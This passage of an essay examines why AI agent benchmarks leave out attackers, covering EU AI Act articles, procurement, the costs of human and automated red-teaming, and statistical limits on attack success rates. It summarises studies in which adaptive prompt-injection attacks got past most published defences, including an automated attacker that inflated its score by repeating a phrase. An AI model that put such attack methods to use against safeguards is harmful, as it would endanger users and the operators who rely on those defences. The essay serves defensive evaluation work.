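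Anthropic seems to follow this approach in its launch table. It ran each model at the highest available effort unless otherwise noted. In three rows, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design, the Fable 5.2 column gives scores for Mythos 5.2. This is a related model whose advanced cybersecurity abilities are open only to approved users. Those scores help readers judge how far the technology has come, but Fable 5.2 customers get a different product, because its safeguards pass many questions on those subjects to weaker models.

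Arp and colleagues consider adversarial evaluation mandatory in security research. But they accept controlled experiments as a legitimate way to study particular aspects of a system, provided that researchers also test it in realistic conditions where possible.

Where an adversarial test came long after the capability benchmark, the omission looks more like a gap that another group of researchers eventually filled than a planned division of labour. Under such a plan, the second test should appear soon after the first, cover the same systems and reach the same readers. The actual delay has varied a great deal. NIST began its speaker recognition evaluations in 1996, and the first ASVspoof challenge came 19 years later. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, ten years before RobustBench. For AI agents the delay was much shorter, since AgentDojo appeared in 2024, the same year as tau-bench and OSWorld.

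Coverage is also uneven. RobustBench mostly ranks networks built to resist attacks, while the widely quoted ImageNet rankings cover ordinary ones. NIST comes closest to dividing the work properly, because it tests both face recognition and spoof detection, though it scores them separately.

The argument is also harder to make when dealing with an opponent is part of the job. A speech recogniser's ability to turn clear speech into text makes sense without an attacker, but an intrusion detector has no such separate ability, because its purpose is to catch people who are trying to avoid detection. A high score against attackers who never react shows how it performs under easy conditions. Most AI agents are somewhere in between. Booking a hotel is a skill in itself, but doing it well includes ignoring text on a web page that is meant to change the booking.

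Even a sound capability test can mislead people who use it for another purpose. Koch and colleagues observe that an established benchmark signals to companies that a model will do as well in real use as it did on the test. A score that shows a system at its best can't support that conclusion. The division of labour therefore justifies running a test without an attacker, but not using the result alone to sell or choose a product that strangers can reach.

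### What the law and large buyers could change

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It specifically mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Article 13 requires the instructions for such a system to state the levels of all three that the provider has tested and that users can expect. A buyer would find information on ability and on resistance to attack in the same document.

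However, the Act's high-risk category is narrow. It covers software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, for example. It leaves out systems that only verify a person's identity, such as a bank's voice check. The Act's introductory text also says components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. An AI shopkeeper probably isn't high-risk either. So Article 15 would not apply to most of the systems in the cases above, even though attackers have an obvious interest in them.

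The word "appropriate" is also vague. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't require testing against an adaptive attacker, so a provider might try to comply by testing against a fixed set of old attacks. Technical standards could add these requirements, and the article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

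Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, in order to find and reduce risks to society as a whole. It doesn't require them to publish an attack success rate next to a model's coding score. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to run more attack tests but little reason to change what they advertise.

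A large buyer could do more than that without any new law. Sears's competition changed how speech researchers worked because the winner got the grant. Biometrics vendors let laboratories attack their products to get the FIDO Alliance's certificate. A bank or government department buying an AI agent could likewise reject any bid without both the share of tasks completed and the attack success rate, measured on the product as delivered.

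The contract would have to specify who attacks the product. If the buyer published a fixed list of attacks, vendors would prepare for that list. If vendors chose their own testers, they would have little reason to choose persistent ones. A hired firm can also miss a kind of attack that an independent researcher finds, as happened with Claude Code. To find such attacks, a buyer needs testers who are independent of the vendor and can adapt their attacks to the product. The buyer also has to pay them to test again whenever the vendor changes the product.

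## Costs: what an adversarial test takes to build, run and keep current

A buyer who orders new attacks every time a product changes must pay for them each time. Benchmark builders face the same recurring cost, which could partly explain why benchmarks omit attackers, even if nobody has a motive to leave them out. If no company advertised its scores and no reviewer asked for them, builders would still need money and skilled people to add an attacker, and some would decide not to add one.

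Safety benchmarks offer a rough check on this, because their builders set out to find faults. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them. They found that 81% test only for risks the builders had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts, and that only 33 search for new ways to trigger a known kind of failure. Many of these benchmarks cover harms such as bias, which can occur without an attacker, so the 81% isn't the share that lack an attacker they need. But it suggests that even builders who are looking for faults often choose fixed items.

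### Deciding who the attacker is

An adversarial test needs a threat model as well as tasks and a scoring rule. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that the harm and the way an attacker causes it depend on the setting. Image researchers avoided most of the work of defining a threat model by agreeing on a limit to how much an attacker could change the pixels, which thousands of papers then reused. Nobody has found an equally convenient limit for an agent that reads email.

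Pairing tasks with attacker goals saves some labour. For *AgentDyn*, a newer test of prompt injection, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks and 28 attacker goals by hand and got 560 attack cases from them. They also had to decide where an attacker could plausibly plant text. In one AgentDojo task, the planted text is in the main body of a website that belongs to Dora, an acquaintance of the user. Li and colleagues objected that Dora had no reason to attack anyone, so they put theirs in an advertising banner, which a stranger could buy. Decisions like this take more thought than money, but they change how hard the test is.

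### Paying people to attack

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for one round of human attacks. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total.

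That is about $20 an hour, which is cheap for skilled work, probably because bounty programmes pay for results instead of time. The $95,000 also doesn't include the cost of the staff who chose the participants and ran the programme. The programme covered one system and one kind of misuse, with the model's own user as the attacker. Testing 20 leaderboard models the same way would cost $1.9 million in bounties, unless attackers could reuse much of their work.

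*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that attracted more than 500 people to 40 prompt injection challenges with $20,000 in prizes, far less than the first Gray Swan competition offered.

Automated attacks can cost little to run. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to break into test networks of computers. The most expensive experiment cost about $15, and in one network the system took over all 15 important machines in 12 to 18 minutes. Those networks had known weaknesses, so the price is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a well-defended AI agent.

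### Checking that an attacked item is still fair

People have to check the results of an adversarial test, because an attack can exploit a flaw in the test instead of the system. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested blacked out the secret that the attacker was supposed to steal. This made some of the attacker's goals impossible, so the team had to leave them out. The scoring program also scored some contest entries incorrectly, so human judges settled appeals. In a separate experiment, an automated attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The team ended up checking its attacks by hand. Dynabench also needed people to confirm that each item that fooled a model had a correct label.

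AI systems can do some of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of having Claude Opus 4.7 check a test item for faults at about $0.60, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 items. Those were ordinary items, without planted instructions. Planted instructions might mislead the checker as well as the agent, so a careful builder would still have people check a sample.

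### Running the test

Agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and runs each one five times. That makes 500 runs for each agent. If the builders add ten attacks per task and repeat those five times too, they need another 5,000 runs, for a total of 5,500. With $T$ tasks, $R$ repeats and $A$ attacks per task,

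$$\text{runs} = T \times R \times (1 + A)$$

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, runs each task five times per agent and had 101 agents on its leaderboard. Adding ten attacks per task, each also run five times, would raise the leaderboard's total from about 45,000 runs to about 494,000.

Whether this is affordable depends on the price of a run. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks cost $4 to run on GPT-4o and its 629 attack cases $35. Longer tasks cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices from $7.80 to $2,829 for taking one agent through GAIA once. It also reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. That averages $1.84 a run, which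 gives these prices for the 100-task example:

| Test of one agent | Runs | Cost at $1.84 a run |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks, five repeats | 500 | $920 |
| The same, plus one fixed attack per task, tried once | 600 | $1,104 |
| The same, plus ten fixed attacks per task, five repeats | 5,500 | $10,120 |
| The same, plus an attacker with 800 tries per task | 80,500 | $148,120 |

The last row uses the upper limit that Nasr and colleagues set for their automated search. The search can stop sooner if it succeeds, and they found that it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries.

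Published prices can be badly wrong, however. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reconstructed the cost of one 50-task run listed at $489.29 and got $41.76. The two figures differ in how they count text the model had already processed, which providers charge less for. Prices also vary widely between models. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) came out, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the same amount of input. Testing the newest models remains expensive, and *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars.

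The methods that save money on ordinary benchmarks may not suit attacks. For simple question-and-answer tests, Hugging Face reports that researchers can cut the computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best general method keeps only tasks of medium difficulty and saves a factor of 2 to 3.5. A tester who applied that method to attacks would discard the ones that rarely work, which may be the only ones that work at all against a well-defended product.

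### Attacks that stop working

AgentDojo's standard attack, the "important message", succeeded in nearly half of cases against GPT-4o in 2024. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on GPT-5 Mini the following year, using a selection of AgentDojo cases, its success rate was 0%.

Li and colleagues used the same attack in *AgentDyn* and admit that their attacks are "relatively weak against the latest frontier models". They suspect that developers have trained newer models to resist the attack's well-known wording, so they based their main results on slightly older models. They think their attacks are weak because research on attacks has fallen well behind research on defences.

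The admission only partly undermines *AgentDyn*, because the benchmark mainly tests whether defences let agents get useful work done. Its tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. One filter mistook so many of these instructions for attacks that GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 53% to zero with no attacker present. Stronger attacks wouldn't change that result, but a low attack success rate on *AgentDyn* is weak evidence that a new model is safe.

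Somebody has to keep writing new attacks for as long as people use an adversarial benchmark. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and promised to keep AgentDojo up to date. An ordinary benchmark also goes out of date when models start to get everything right, but people can tell from the high scores that it has become too easy. When the attacks in an adversarial benchmark are out of date, a reader may mistake the high scores for good security.

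### How much of the omission would remain?

These costs are a much better explanation for the lack of adaptive attackers than for the lack of any attacks at all. A builder could add one fixed attack per task with a fifth more runs, and AgentDojo's full set of attack cases cost less than a restaurant meal for two. A company that runs 14 benchmarks for a launch page can afford that. So if nobody gained from leaving attackers out, simple attack tests would probably be common in agent benchmarks. Tests with skilled, persistent attackers would still be rare, because they need people, checking and upkeep that most research groups can't pay for.

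Cost was a better excuse for leaving out adversarial conditions in some of the earlier cases. Lincoln Laboratory could not rent an automated attacker in 1999, and the ImageNet organisers didn't have the entrants' programs.

### What a failed attack shows

Money doesn't solve every problem. As with the Go programs, a failed attack shows only that this attack failed. For the same cases and the same rules,

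$$\text{success rate of the best possible attacker} \;\ge\; \text{success rate of the attacker tested}$$

A measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve, apart from chance and scoring errors. A capability score can also be too low, since a model might do better with better instructions, but that error usually makes a buyer too cautious. Underestimating an attacker makes the buyer too confident.

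Statistics can put an upper limit on the success rate, but only for a narrow question. Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds. If each had probability $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

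The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a tester needs 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

In the example above, 5,000 attacked runs without a success seem to put the limit at 0.06%. But if an agent always responds to the same attack on the same task in the same way, the five repeats add no information, so $n$ is 1,000 and the limit is 0.3%. If the ten attacks are ten wordings used on every task, and the model has learned to recognise all ten, $n$ is effectively 10 and the limit is about 26%.

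As the tests of Claude Code showed, even a correct upper limit on the attack success rate applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini show this more starkly. They used 80 AgentDojo cases. If the cases were independent, zero successful attacks would give an upper limit of just under 4%, but their automated search succeeded in 75% of cases.

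### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

That comparison was part of a larger test, in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

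For prompt injection, the team also compared AgentDojo's standard attack with its own search. These are some of the results:

| Model and defence | Standard attack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filter PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
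| GPT-5 Mini with the filter PIGuard | 0% | 49% |

The standard attack's results didn't distinguish the last two rows from each other or from GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. The search's results did, and they suggest that PIGuard makes attacks harder. But the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed from 72% to 54%.

On each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the software attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the software's search succeeded on 69% of them. But up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, and the search ran once. Only three people tried all 29, and one of them beat the software, with a success rate of 75%.

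Image researchers had a similar experience years earlier, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of a set of new defences. Much of this evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers, including Carlini, who also worked on the study by Nasr and colleagues. They are good at breaking defences, and an ordinary criminal may be worse at it. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some filters, the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see.

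The study left out defences that make the agent commit to a plan before it reads outside text, because its attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios, so it doesn't show that every defence fails. But on *AgentDyn*, where agents have to change their plans as they go, one defence of this kind blocked every attack and also kept the agent from completing any task.

### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

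Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models are harder to test under attack than image classifiers were. The limit on pixel changes let a computer search efficiently for a strong attack on an image classifier. Attackers can write anything to a language model, and searching for the best text is much less efficient. People may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and therefore about whether an attack succeeded. The AI judges that testers often use may be wrong or may themselves be vulnerable to attack. A defence that works like the judge can get a near-perfect score simply because the two make the same mistakes.

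Companies also update their models without announcing it. If an attack worked in March and fails in May, an outside researcher may be unable to tell whether the company fixed the general weakness or blocked that one attack. The researcher also can't go back and test the March version.

Tests of prompt injection avoid some of these problems, because a program can check whether the agent sent the money. But Rando and colleagues point out that a good test needs a realistic environment with working tools, and that adding tasks to such an environment is expensive.

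Rando and colleagues also discuss the reply that the field has stopped working on toy problems. This reply has considerable merit, since few real attackers ever needed to obey the pixel limits, and part of the new difficulty comes from using a more realistic threat model. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little progress against the most determined attackers. They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrow, well-defined problems, and that those who want to expose a real danger say so and worry less about precise measurement.

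### Fixed items or changing ones

Fixed test items make systems easier to compare but stop attackers from adapting, as in DARPA's tests of intrusion detectors. Attackers who do adapt may try harder against one system than another, so a lower attack success rate doesn't always mean a safer system.

Researchers compare attack success rates even when one counts a single try and the other counts the best of many. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to comparing the share of patients who survive three years on one drug with the share who survive two years on another, which nobody would do in a medical trial. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things and the tests measure those things accurately. Whether the things are comparable depends on the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under and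 what counts as success.

A benchmark gives up less if it fixes the attacker rather than the attacks. RobustBench does this for images by running the same attack programs on every network. Automated attackers could do the same for language models. They are cheap enough to run on every entrant, and a tester can allow the same number of tries against each model. But developers can train a model against a known program until the program fails, without making the model any safer from other attackers. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target. The program also needs a version number, because a better attacker would make every system look worse than it did the year before.

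Prize competitions find attacks that software misses, and they keep finding new ones. They are less useful for ranking models because contestants put more effort into some models than others, as they did in Gray Swan's late-2025 competition. Organisers could assign contestants to models at random and ask for a minimum number of tries on each, though fewer people might then enter.

Hidden items that change from round to round make it harder for developers to prepare for particular attacks. Organisers can keep some old items in each round to tell whether scores fell because the systems got worse or because the new items were harder. Even ordinary agent benchmarks often lack hidden items. A review of 17 of them, cited by Hugging Face, found that seven had no hidden test set and another five had an unsuitable one. Attacks are hard to hide when the tester reaches a model through the company's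 own service, because the company receives every attack the tester sends. Since the organisers write the items in advance, nobody adapts them to the system under test.

Reporting results by attacker budget would help with all three methods. The tester would publish the share of cases in which the attacker had succeeded after, say, one, ten and a hundred tries, rather than a single rate. The budget could also be measured in hours or dollars. Anthropic already collects some of this information, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up to its earlier study, describes how attackers report the time they spent developing each attempt. These reports rely on the attackers' memory and honesty, so the figures are rough, but they are still useful.

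The results from Nasr and colleagues show why an attacker's budget of tries matters. With no added defence, the automated search eventually succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in three-quarters of cases against GPT-5 Mini. Successful attacks typically took 13 tries against Gemini and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. That difference would matter a lot to a shop that blocks an account after 20 suspicious messages, but the final success rate would matter more to a bank whose attackers can keep opening new accounts.

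A budget also lets a buyer compare the work an attack takes with what an attacker could gain. An office vending machine with $1,000 of stock doesn't need to withstand 4,720 hours of skilled work, but an agent that can move a company's money might.
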